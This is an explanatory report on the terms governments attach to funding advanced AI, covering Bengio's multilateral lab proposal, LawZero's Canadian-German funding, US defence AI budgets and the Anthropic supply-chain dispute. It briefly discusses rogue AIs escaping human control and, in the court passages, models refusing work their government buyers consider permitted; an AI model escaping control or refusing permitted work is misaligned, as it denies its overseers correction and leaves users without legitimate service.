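# Conditions on public funding of advanced AI research and limits on the concentration of power

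## What public funding of advanced AI is and why its terms matter

Public funding of advanced AI is state support for the development of highly capable AI systems. A government may give a laboratory a grant, sign a contract with it, let it use a public supercomputer, lend it money, guarantee a loan from another lender, or buy shares in it. Governments provide this support to get safer systems or better science, and sometimes to gain military advantage, an economic lead over other countries, or power over opponents at home. The funding terms partly determine what the laboratory may do with the money. In 2023 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that democracies negotiate those terms together and rule out any aim that concentrates power. It is unclear whether governments can agree on such terms, and even less clear who would enforce them.

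### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. That year the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

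A company can do that only while it controls every copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Meta, for example, has published the weights of its Llama models and cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded.

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is the main reason frontier AI costs so much. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. They expect the price of a leading training run to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the price of the machines it runs on from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Few universities or charities have that much money, so a laboratory that wants to work at the frontier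 will mostly have to get it from investors or a state.

States fund advanced AI in several ways. Canada's 2025 budget set aside C$925.6 million over five years for AI infrastructure to give Canadian companies and researchers more compute, according to the law firm Bennett Jones's *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025* (2025). In June 2026 the government announced that it would also buy shares in promising AI firms, hoping to create "national champions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). A grant pays for a research project and does not have to be repaid. Under a contract, the government buys something, such as a translation system for its diplomats. Under a loan guarantee, the state pays only if the borrower defaults. Each form gives the government a different degree of influence over the recipient after the funding is provided.

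The funder is the government or group of governments that pays, and the recipient is the laboratory or company it supports. A funding condition is a term the recipient must meet to receive or keep the support. For example, the recipient might have to let outside testers examine each new model before receiving the next instalment. A purpose clause is a funding condition about how the funded model is used, such as a ban on putting it into weapons.

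Power concentration means that a person, company or government gains so much control through AI that others can no longer check it. A ruling party might use AI to monitor cameras and online discussion and to direct the police, until no opposition can organise. Companies can also gain this kind of control. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a scenario in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. AGI means AI that does essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. He calls this scenario a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

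### Bengio's argument

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy*, starts from the danger of "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, either because somebody instructed them to or because nobody controls them any more. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning, wants regulation but does not expect it to work perfectly, because some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will skimp on safety when they compete, and criminals will ignore the law. He therefore argues that humanity also needs laboratories that build safe AI systems at least as capable as the rogue ones, as a second line of defence.

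These laboratories would have to work largely in secret. Bengio argues that attackers, human or artificial, could design around any defence they can read about, and he would also keep advances in AI capabilities confidential. This secrecy makes it much more important who controls the laboratories, because they would hold some of the most powerful AI in the world and the public could not inspect their work. Bengio warns that if regulators let only a few laboratories work on the most dangerous systems, the people who run them may end up with excessive power.

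Bengio concludes that the laboratories should be nonprofit, although private investors could probably find the money faster. Investors expect rising revenue, so they would push a laboratory to expand its market share, which he equates with economic dominance. A company in that position keeps its discoveries from competitors. It also has a reason to build AI that can act on its own, which is riskier but has far more commercial uses.

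That leaves governments as the main source of money, but Bengio distrusts them too. He writes that state funding may come with "strings attached", because governments could exploit advances in AI to gain military dominance, economic dominance over other countries, or political dominance over domestic opponents. He means democratic governments, since only democracies would take part. He proposes keeping the laboratories independent of every government and having democratic nations negotiate the funding together, so that the participating laboratories can "by common accord, rule out power-concentration objectives" and governance mechanisms can enforce the decision.

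He has several reasons for wanting a group of democracies rather than one. Governments may have to cooperate to deploy the defences at all, since computer viruses cross borders. A single country with the most advanced AI would also hold too much power. If one member of a group collapsed into authoritarian rule or accidentally produced a rogue AI, the others would have AI of comparable strength. And laboratories that pursue different approaches and share their results tend to make faster progress, as in academic research. He excludes dictatorships because, in his view, they care most about keeping power and act too confidently on a single interpretation of the facts. He compares them to a machine-learning system that considers only one hypothesis. He compares democratic decision-making to Bayesian reasoning, which weighs all the plausible hypotheses, although most real parliaments fall short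 of that ideal.

Bengio proposes a multilateral umbrella organisation above the laboratories. It would coordinate their work, set governance rules and safety standards for the whole network, and possibly pool compute and part of the funding. It would also work with a globally representative body that sets safety protocols for all countries, including dictatorships. He wants a link to an institution such as the United Nations so that a few rich countries do not accumulate power at the expense of the Global South.

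The article gives the least detail on enforcement. Bengio writes in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, his short summary, that the plan depends on strong governance mechanisms with an international and democratic mandate, but he does not describe any. The article includes no voting rule, inspector or penalty, and it does not explain what the umbrella organisation could do to a government that broke the agreement. The exclusion is also not quite complete. The rule he spells out would forbid the laboratories to use AI for military or economic dominance, but domestic political dominance appears only later, among the conditions that governments might attach. The laboratories would "collaborate closely" with member countries' national-security agencies, which would help to deploy the defences. These gaps are understandable in a short essay by a computer scientist,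 but anyone writing the funding agreement will face them almost immediately.

### What has to be true for it to work

Some of the argument's premises concern AI itself. Superhuman systems have to be possible fairly soon, and defensive AI has to be able to beat rogue AI. No funding agreement can settle those. The others concern money and governments, and the following sections test them against real contracts, laws and treaties:

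- Funders' aims affect what a laboratory builds, and do not just fill the minister's speech.
- A laboratory can take most of its money from governments and stay independent of them.
- Somebody can write the exclusion in words that separate defence from dominance, although much of AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications.
- Democracies that negotiate together will settle on safer aims than each would choose alone.
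- Somebody can detect a breach and make it costly, even when the government in breach is one of those paying.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about joint negotiation, which seems to hold only in part. Germany will not knowingly fund Canadian dominance over Germany, so negotiation should remove aims that set the members against each other. It does much less to remove an aim that all the members share against an outsider, such as catching up with the United States or China. It may do nothing to protect a member government's domestic opponents, who take no part in the negotiation. A joint project could even concentrate power further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours a US-led allied project, concedes that such a project might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

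In an ordinary grant, the funder makes sure the recipient follows the terms. When the terms are meant to limit the concentration of power, someone has to enforce them against the funder, and a laboratory that could lose its budget by complaining is badly placed to do so.

### What Bengio has done since

Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, asked who would control superhuman AI, to what ends, and whether such concentrated power could threaten democracy. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal. Its main project is "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions about the world without having goals of its own and could serve as a check on AI agents.

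LawZero's first funding was philanthropic. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reports a team of 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. A Gates Foundation grant later took the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In January 2026 LawZero appointed a board under Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands, and that the board would help keep the work from becoming "a tool of domination". The board provides some governance, but it binds LawZero and not the governments that might fund it.

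Bengio's later writing on international projects has taken on some of the aims he was wary of in 2023. He, Abecassis and 27 others wrote the *Blueprint* of November 2025, which urges mid-sized powers to pool their compute, researchers and data and build frontier models together. The *Blueprint* argues that such a partnership is essential for its members' sovereignty, democratic values, economic competitiveness and national security. It mainly seeks to escape dependence on American and Chinese systems, not to dominate other countries. But it objects to relying on published models partly because Meta's licence for Llama forbids most military applications, and it argues that defence planners should not depend on systems whose legal use somebody else can revoke. The two positions are compatible, because Bengio's 2023 rule was aimed at military dominance and not at every military use. Still, a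 negotiator would have trouble getting Bengio and his co-authors to accept a broad ban on military use.

A month later, Bengio returned to the global view in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), which identifies three kinds of catastrophic risk: chaos caused by weak actors with destructive tools, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. The essay appeared in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection on the economics of transformative AI. Bengio argues that societies can flourish only if they manage the technology as a global public good. He is making a claim about how the world should run AI. In economics, a public good is something nobody can easily be shut out of, like clean air, but the order to Anthropic showed how easily a government can shut people out of a frontier model. In slides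 for the European Systemic Risk Board, Bengio argued that market forces and national competition cannot manage AGI on their own.

LawZero was by then moving towards state funding. On 14 February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI that names LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) lists the ministers' stated aims as economic security, competitiveness, democratic resilience and less dependence on foreign technology. Days later, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Canada had signed a letter of intent to support the laboratory. By July LawZero had roughly 40 staff and was working on products it could sell. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin (2026), in *The small team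 in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that he was seeking federal money for growth and compute.

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, several times what it had reported raising from philanthropy. Canada will contribute up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). LawZero will spend the money on staff, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

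Two democracies are jointly funding an independent nonprofit that works on safe AI, which is probably the closest anyone has come to Bengio's proposal. It is much smaller than the proposal, with one laboratory instead of a network and no umbrella organisation. The ministers' reasons were largely national. In the announcement by LawZero (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promises AI built "on Canadian terms", the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, talks about jobs and helping Canadian industries compete, and Bengio welcomes the gain in both countries' technological sovereignty. Ministers say such things about nearly every grant, so the quotations are weak evidence of what the agreement requires, but they do show how the two governments justified the spending to their voters.

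LawZero has also slightly changed how it describes itself. It used to say it was a nonprofit so as to be "insulated from market and government pressures", and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* still quoted that line in September. On its website, LawZero now thanks its "government partners" and claims insulation only from market pressures. The change may just be copy-editing. The funding agreement would be better evidence, but the announcement discloses none of its conditions, including any on military use, who may hold the weights, or which requests from its two funders LawZero may refuse.

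## Checking whether military aims come with the money

The announcement of Canadian and German support for LawZero left out the conditions, so outsiders need other evidence to tell whether the money has a military purpose. The budget line is the easiest to find. Officials who run a defence programme have to justify it by its benefit to the armed forces, which affects the projects they pick and how they judge the results. When a laboratory that improved image recognition on a defence grant asks for a second year of funding, it will probably have to explain what the improvement did for drones or satellites.

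Civilian funding can also serve a military aim through its terms of use. A science ministry may pay for a model under an agreement that lets every other department use it, including the defence ministry. This is close to the default for inventions in the United States, where the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gives the government a free licence to any invention that a recipient makes with a federal research grant. The licence covers military as well as civilian agencies.

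Classified work makes a military aim harder to see. Staff need security clearances and cannot publish what they find, and the laboratory's own board may not be allowed to learn what the model does. A laboratory can also come to depend on military income without ever deciding to become a defence contractor. It might get 5 per cent of its revenue from a defence ministry, hire cleared engineers and build secure offices for them, and four years later get 40 per cent. Turning down the next request would then mean dismissing a large part of the staff.

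The best evidence on this comes from the United States, where the government publishes its defence budget in detail and one supplier went to court over a military contract term it had refused.

### The American request for fiscal 2027

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is open about its aims. For fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026, it asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command systems, which link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of the budget lists four main items, which add up to slightly less than the total:

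- $46.0 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", meaning computing infrastructure that the government owns
- $6.8 billion to build AI into military platforms, systems and office work
- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders make decisions, and the Joint Fires Network
- $2.2 billion for research and development

The arsenal would consist of hardened data centres at several sites, secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence, and the chips and supercomputers to fill them. The department would rent commercial capacity when it needed more. The intelligence agencies would also use the arsenal, and an official told DefenseScoop that it would support AI across the whole federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*). DefenseScoop puts the plan at $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027. The $46 billion figure may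 be higher because it covers more than one year.

The department openly says that it wants the money "to ensure continued American dominance in AI-enabled warfare", which is almost word for word what Bengio wanted democracies to rule out. Less than 4 per cent of the request is for research, but the rest still matters to laboratories because whoever owns the computers has a large say in what runs on them. At the prices that Abecassis and colleagues expect in 2028, $46 billion would buy the machines for two leading training runs. The department would then have the means to train a frontier model of its own, though it has not announced that it will.

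Congress has not provided the $46 billion. The administration put it into a $350 billion package that was to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. In May the House Armed Services Committee left the package out of its defence policy bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reported that House Republicans offered $60 billion for defence instead in July. The Senate did not vote on any such framework before the midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress.

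The Senate Appropriations Committee has saved nearly $69 billion of the package by moving it into the regular defence bill. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion of that for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, which leaves about $13 billion for everything else, too little for the arsenal. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that on 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that reconciliation would not be the path next year and spoke of "different vehicles". The same day the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Congress has until 11 December to agree on funding,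 and one Democratic member of the House, Joe Courtney, expects it to extend last year's budget into March, with exceptions for urgent programmes.

The two appropriations committees objected to the budgeting, not to the aim of dominance. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money is unpredictable, and that the government had committed only half of the last such package almost a year after Congress passed it. The complaint also matters for funding conditions, because legislators who vote on a programme every year can ask what it is for and add or remove conditions each time. If they approve several years of money at once, they give up most of that opportunity.

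### What the 2025 contracts show

In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcements were vague, with Google promising "innovation and efficiency". The terms were not public until the news site The Intercept sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described those pages 14 months after the companies had signed.

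The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting". All four agreements also had an information-sharing clause, under which the company and the armed forces share data with each other. As Biddle points out, the companies were doing much more than selling software. They were helping the department work out what to do with their models, and the prototypes later became the basis for the AI tools on its classified networks.

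The papers are limited as evidence. The government blacked out many passages, and it has released OpenAI's contract for classified deployment but not yet the equivalents for the other three. The papers also show what the department wanted to be able to do with the models, which may differ from what it has done. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, reads them as proof that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. She may well be right, but military advantage is a broad enough purpose to include routine work such as scheduling truck repairs.

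Still, a reader in July 2025 could have learned more from that one sentence stating the purpose than from all the press releases.

### The dispute over "all lawful use"

Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude, its family of models, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. By late 2025 the two sides were negotiating over those limits. The department wanted "all lawful use", a contract term that lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits set by the developer. Emails between Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later came out in court. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) describes months of back and forth over the two exclusions.

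In February 2026 the talks collapsed. Hegseth first proposed invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Days later he instead declared Anthropic a danger to the armed forces. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. In March the department formalized the label under two separate laws.

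The designation threatened far more than Anthropic's $200 million contract, which was small for a company that the stock market valued at almost $2 trillion in November. Hegseth also told the department's contractors, suppliers and partners to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), and the company warned that it could lose billions.

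OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks at almost the same time. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the deal excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The wording OpenAI published at the time barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where the limit depends on department policy alone, the department can remove it by changing that policy.

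Anthropic sued in two courts, because the two laws send challenges to different places, and got two different answers.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled them "illegal and baseless". She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond. She did not believe that they feared sabotage, because they had tried to compel Anthropic to supply its technology just before calling the company a threat, and they went on discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work. The government had also argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to models inside national-security systems, but Lin found that it had none. She also wrote, however, that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal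 Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In their view the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work that the department considers necessary and within the contract. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the version already on government systems. The majority thought it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to the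 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

In the appeals ruling, the judges counted training a model to refuse certain work as evidence of a security risk. That should worry anyone who plans to enforce a purpose clause through the model itself, because such training is one of the few safeguards that still work on a classified network, where the developer cannot monitor users or switch the model off.

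*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. There was no sign of a settlement by early December 2026. Until the ruling changes, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though other federal agencies may still buy it.

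The rest of the government seems to be on better terms with the company. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signalled that relations were improving. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic was among the companies that met administration officials on 3 December to discuss an accord on internal controls and outside audits. The defence department has not softened its position in public. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. He complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those exclusions are much wider than the two in the court case, and it is not clear whether he meant other terms or was exaggerating.

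### Who should set the limits

The department has a better argument than its conduct suggests. An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts for how it fights, while a company answers mainly to its shareholders. If every supplier wrote its own rules for the use of force, an army would have to follow many different policies, and a commander might learn of one only during an operation. Michael also makes the practical point that the firms in a defence ministry's supply chain mostly make weapons, so a model they may not use for weapons is of little use to them.

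Anthropic replies that today's models are too unreliable to decide on their own whom to kill, and that AI makes it possible to watch a whole population. The developer probably knows more than the buyer about the first claim, which is about engineering. The second is a political judgement, which a company has no special authority to make. But Anthropic was declining to sell a product for two purposes, not trying to decide what the government may do, and the department could buy from three competitors.

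They disagree mostly about how much protection the word "lawful" gives. The department treats the law as a limit that a legitimate authority has already set. But the government that uses the model also interprets the law, sometimes in secret, and can change it with a majority in the legislature. Surveillance laws also date from a time when no agency had enough staff to read everything it collected. So "all lawful use" is a weak safeguard against a government that wants to concentrate power. The alternative offered in 2026 was not very reassuring either, since it left the decision to the chief executive of one company.

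A joint funding agreement could avoid part of this dispute. If several elected governments wrote the exclusions and published them before the work began, a defence ministry could no longer object that a vendor was dictating policy. It could object that an earlier government had limited its choices, but treaties and budgets routinely do that. The ministry might still find a way round the agreement, and the legal limits on governments are a separate problem.

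### From purchases to research grants

The American evidence concerns companies that built their models with private money and then sold access to them. With a research grant, the funder pays before the model exists, so its aims can affect what the laboratory decides to study. Contracts for finished models provide little evidence of this effect. The 2025 contracts fall between these two cases, because the department paid for new prototypes.

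The same department's research budget is more direct evidence. For fiscal 2027 the department wants to move $1.5 billion out of research that it considers underperforming or "non-defense-specific", and to cut basic research from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion. This is only one budget, and some of those projects may have been bad. Still, a researcher whose work has no clear military use now has a good reason to come up with one for the next application. So the premise that funders' aims affect what laboratories build looks sound, at least for defence ministries.

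A grant agreement can set almost the same terms on use as a contract. It can just as easily give the funder a licence for all lawful purposes and require the same two-way sharing of data. The funder is also just as free to end the relationship. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment, but she gave it no right to the department's business. A laboratory that refuses a military request may keep all its legal rights and still not have its grant renewed.

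The supply-chain designation matters less to a laboratory that sells nothing to the armed forces or their contractors, because it has no such sales to lose, but governments have other tools. Michael has said that he would use export controls, among other powers, against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models did not depend on a defence contract either.

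The largest difference is probably bargaining power. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers and investors, and could pay for two lawsuits at once. If Canada or Germany asked for something LawZero did not want to do, it would be in a much weaker position to refuse, and the public might never hear about the request.

### Questions to put to a programme

A military link does not prove that a government is seeking dominance. Even Bengio's laboratories would work with national-security agencies, and a clause that bans military use has to account for that overlap. These questions only help identify the aim, and answering most of them requires the agreement itself rather than the announcement.

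- Which ministry's budget pays? If the money passes through a research council or an investment fund, follow it back to the vote in the legislature, and check how the minister justified it there.
- What purpose does the agreement state, and what do the milestones reward? A preamble about scientific excellence means little if the laboratory gets its second payment for identifying vehicles in drone footage.
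- May the funder pass the model, the weights or the results to its armed forces or intelligence agencies? Check the licence and the data-sharing clause as well as the purpose clause.
- Do any of the limits on use depend on "applicable law" or on a ministry's policy? If so, find out who can change that policy and whether they have to tell the laboratory.
- Is any of the work classified? If it is, ask whether anyone on the laboratory's board, and any outside tester, has the clearance to inspect it.
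- Where will the finished model run? On a government's own secure computers, the laboratory will probably not be able to see what users do with it or withdraw it.
- How much of the laboratory's income comes from defence, counting subcontracts and free computing time, and how much does it expect in three years? It also helps to know how many months it could pay its staff without that money.
- Has the laboratory ever refused a request from this funder, and what happened to its funding afterwards?

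## Checking for economic and domestic political aims

Military money usually passes through a defence ministry, which makes it fairly easy to spot. Economic aims are harder to identify because nearly every government that funds AI hopes for jobs and tax revenue in return. Bengio objected to economic dominance over other countries, and can hardly have meant to rule out those ordinary hopes. Domestic political aims are harder still to identify. Ministers won't write in a grant agreement that the money is meant to weaken the opposition, so a reader has to infer that aim from terms that look like quality control or careful accounting.

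### Ordinary industrial policy and dominance

A rough test of a programme's aims is whether it could still succeed if every other country copied it. If South Korea trains a good model in Korean, it loses nothing when Japan trains one in Japanese. A government that wants to be the world's main supplier does lose when another country catches up, so it has a reason to keep other countries dependent on it. The test only distinguishes aims, and a large economy can end up dominating smaller ones without intending to.

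Most of these programmes are called "sovereign AI". Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, defines this as domestic control over the data, compute, talent and energy that AI needs. He calls sovereignty strong when all of these are domestic and weak when trusted allies control some of them.

South Korea's programme is close to ordinary industrial policy. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models, offered them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in rounds. In return the teams had to develop their models independently. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine, because part of its model came from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rule shuts out foreign developers and Korean firms that would rather adapt a foreign model, which is usually much cheaper, so Korean taxpayers may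 be overpaying. But the programme does not stop anyone in Korea from using ChatGPT, and other countries lose only some sales.

The United States has gone further in two directions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have limited contractors to "American AI Systems", with no component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. That would have excluded France's Mistral, and arguably any American product containing one piece of open-source software from abroad. Companies objected, and GSA removed the ban in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Many governments prefer domestic suppliers, so even the draft was closer to protectionism than to dominance.

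The export policy looks more like a bid for dominance. In July 2025 President Trump created an American AI Exports Program to spread "full-stack" American AI around the world, meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and applications, as TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reported. Companies assemble the packages, and the government can support foreign sales with loans and guarantees. Trump's stated aim is for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. Many countries subsidise exports, and the buyers may get good AI at a low price, but they also get a supplier whose government can cut them off, as it did to Anthropic's foreign users in 2026.

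China's stated aim fails the test. In 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, a position only one country can hold. Frazier describes direct state funding and preferential access to compute, which he reads as a strategy to align Chinese AI with national-security priorities while competing with American and European models. In January 2025 state investors set up an AI fund with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion).

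China's funding conditions favour domestic suppliers more strongly than Korea's. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had required data centres with state money to use only Chinese chips. Those less than 30 per cent finished had to remove any foreign chips already installed. This shuts out Nvidia and other American chipmakers, but it is partly self-defence, because American export controls had already kept China from buying the best chips. The condition alone does not prove an attempt to dominate, and the published goal is better evidence of one.

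How a country distributes its models also affects how much control it gains. Chinese companies often publish their model weights, which gives Beijing less control over foreign users than Washington has over those who depend on American servers. A reader should therefore check the terms on which models are supplied as well as the speeches.

It is unclear whether sovereign AI spreads power or concentrates it. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, expects it to become harder for one or two actors to dominate, because military spending and the demand for local suppliers will help smaller countries develop their own industries. Frazier expects centralisation, because governments that treat AI as a security matter will send the work through approved institutions with security clearances, and because the cost of compute favours large firms with state backing.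 These predictions are mostly compatible, since more countries could have capable AI while each state forms a tighter partnership with one or two companies. Bego also warns of a powerful complex of technology firms and armed forces. This outcome would reduce the threat that a single superpower poses to other countries, but it might make governments more dangerous to their own citizens.

A state can favour one company without writing a funding condition that does so, as France did. According to Frazier, French officials spent much of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 promoting Mistral and attracting capital for it, and President Macron promised investors simpler European rules. Canada's plan to create "national champions" by buying shares would also favour particular companies, and it would make the government a part-owner of companies it regulates.

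### How purchasing terms reach a model's answers

China's 2017 plan also has openly political aims. It expresses the hope that AI will detect shifts in the thinking and mood of groups early, and describes AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. Since 2023 China has also required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", regardless of who funds them. A government with that power does not need funding conditions to control model outputs. In a country whose constitution protects speech, a government has a stronger temptation to use purchasing terms, because it has much more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict speech.

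President Trump relied on that freedom in July 2025 when he signed an order against "woke AI" on the same day as the export order. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

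The administration could point to some real failures. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures, and another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. A government may reasonably refuse to pay for products with such faults.

The order's definition of bias is much weaker than its examples. It gives one example of ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), under which it includes the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarises research on discrimination in hiring could satisfy the truth principle but, on a hostile reading, break the neutrality principle. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

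The budget office issued the implementing guidance in December 2025 and left DEI out of its version of the neutrality principle. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) mostly deals with paperwork. A vendor has to provide its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guides for users, and a way for them to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask for:

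- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a user types anything
- the kinds of answers the vendor's filters block
- the results of bias tests, such as how the model answers matched pairs of political questions
- any changes the vendor made to comply with another country's regulations

Under the guidance, agencies should make these requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under the order, if an agency ends the contract after giving the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem, the vendor also pays to remove the model from the agency's systems. Agencies should avoid asking for the model's weights. The guidance does not bind national-security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

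A vendor could comply by writing a separate system prompt for its government customers, which would leave everyone else's answers unchanged. Retraining the model for the government would also affect schools, newspapers and foreign users, because companies generally sell one underlying model to many customers. Neither the order nor the guidance requires retraining, but outsiders would have trouble telling which method a company had used.

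Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and requiring only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. These are flaws if the aim is accuracy, but if the aim is political, stricter inspection by the same officials would make things worse.

GSA's draft clause of March 2026 was tougher. It restored DEI as the example of dogma, gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing work because of their vendor's policies. It also let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret. A single purchasing document therefore combined a preference for American suppliers, a rule about political content and the all-purpose licence that Anthropic had refused to give the defence department.

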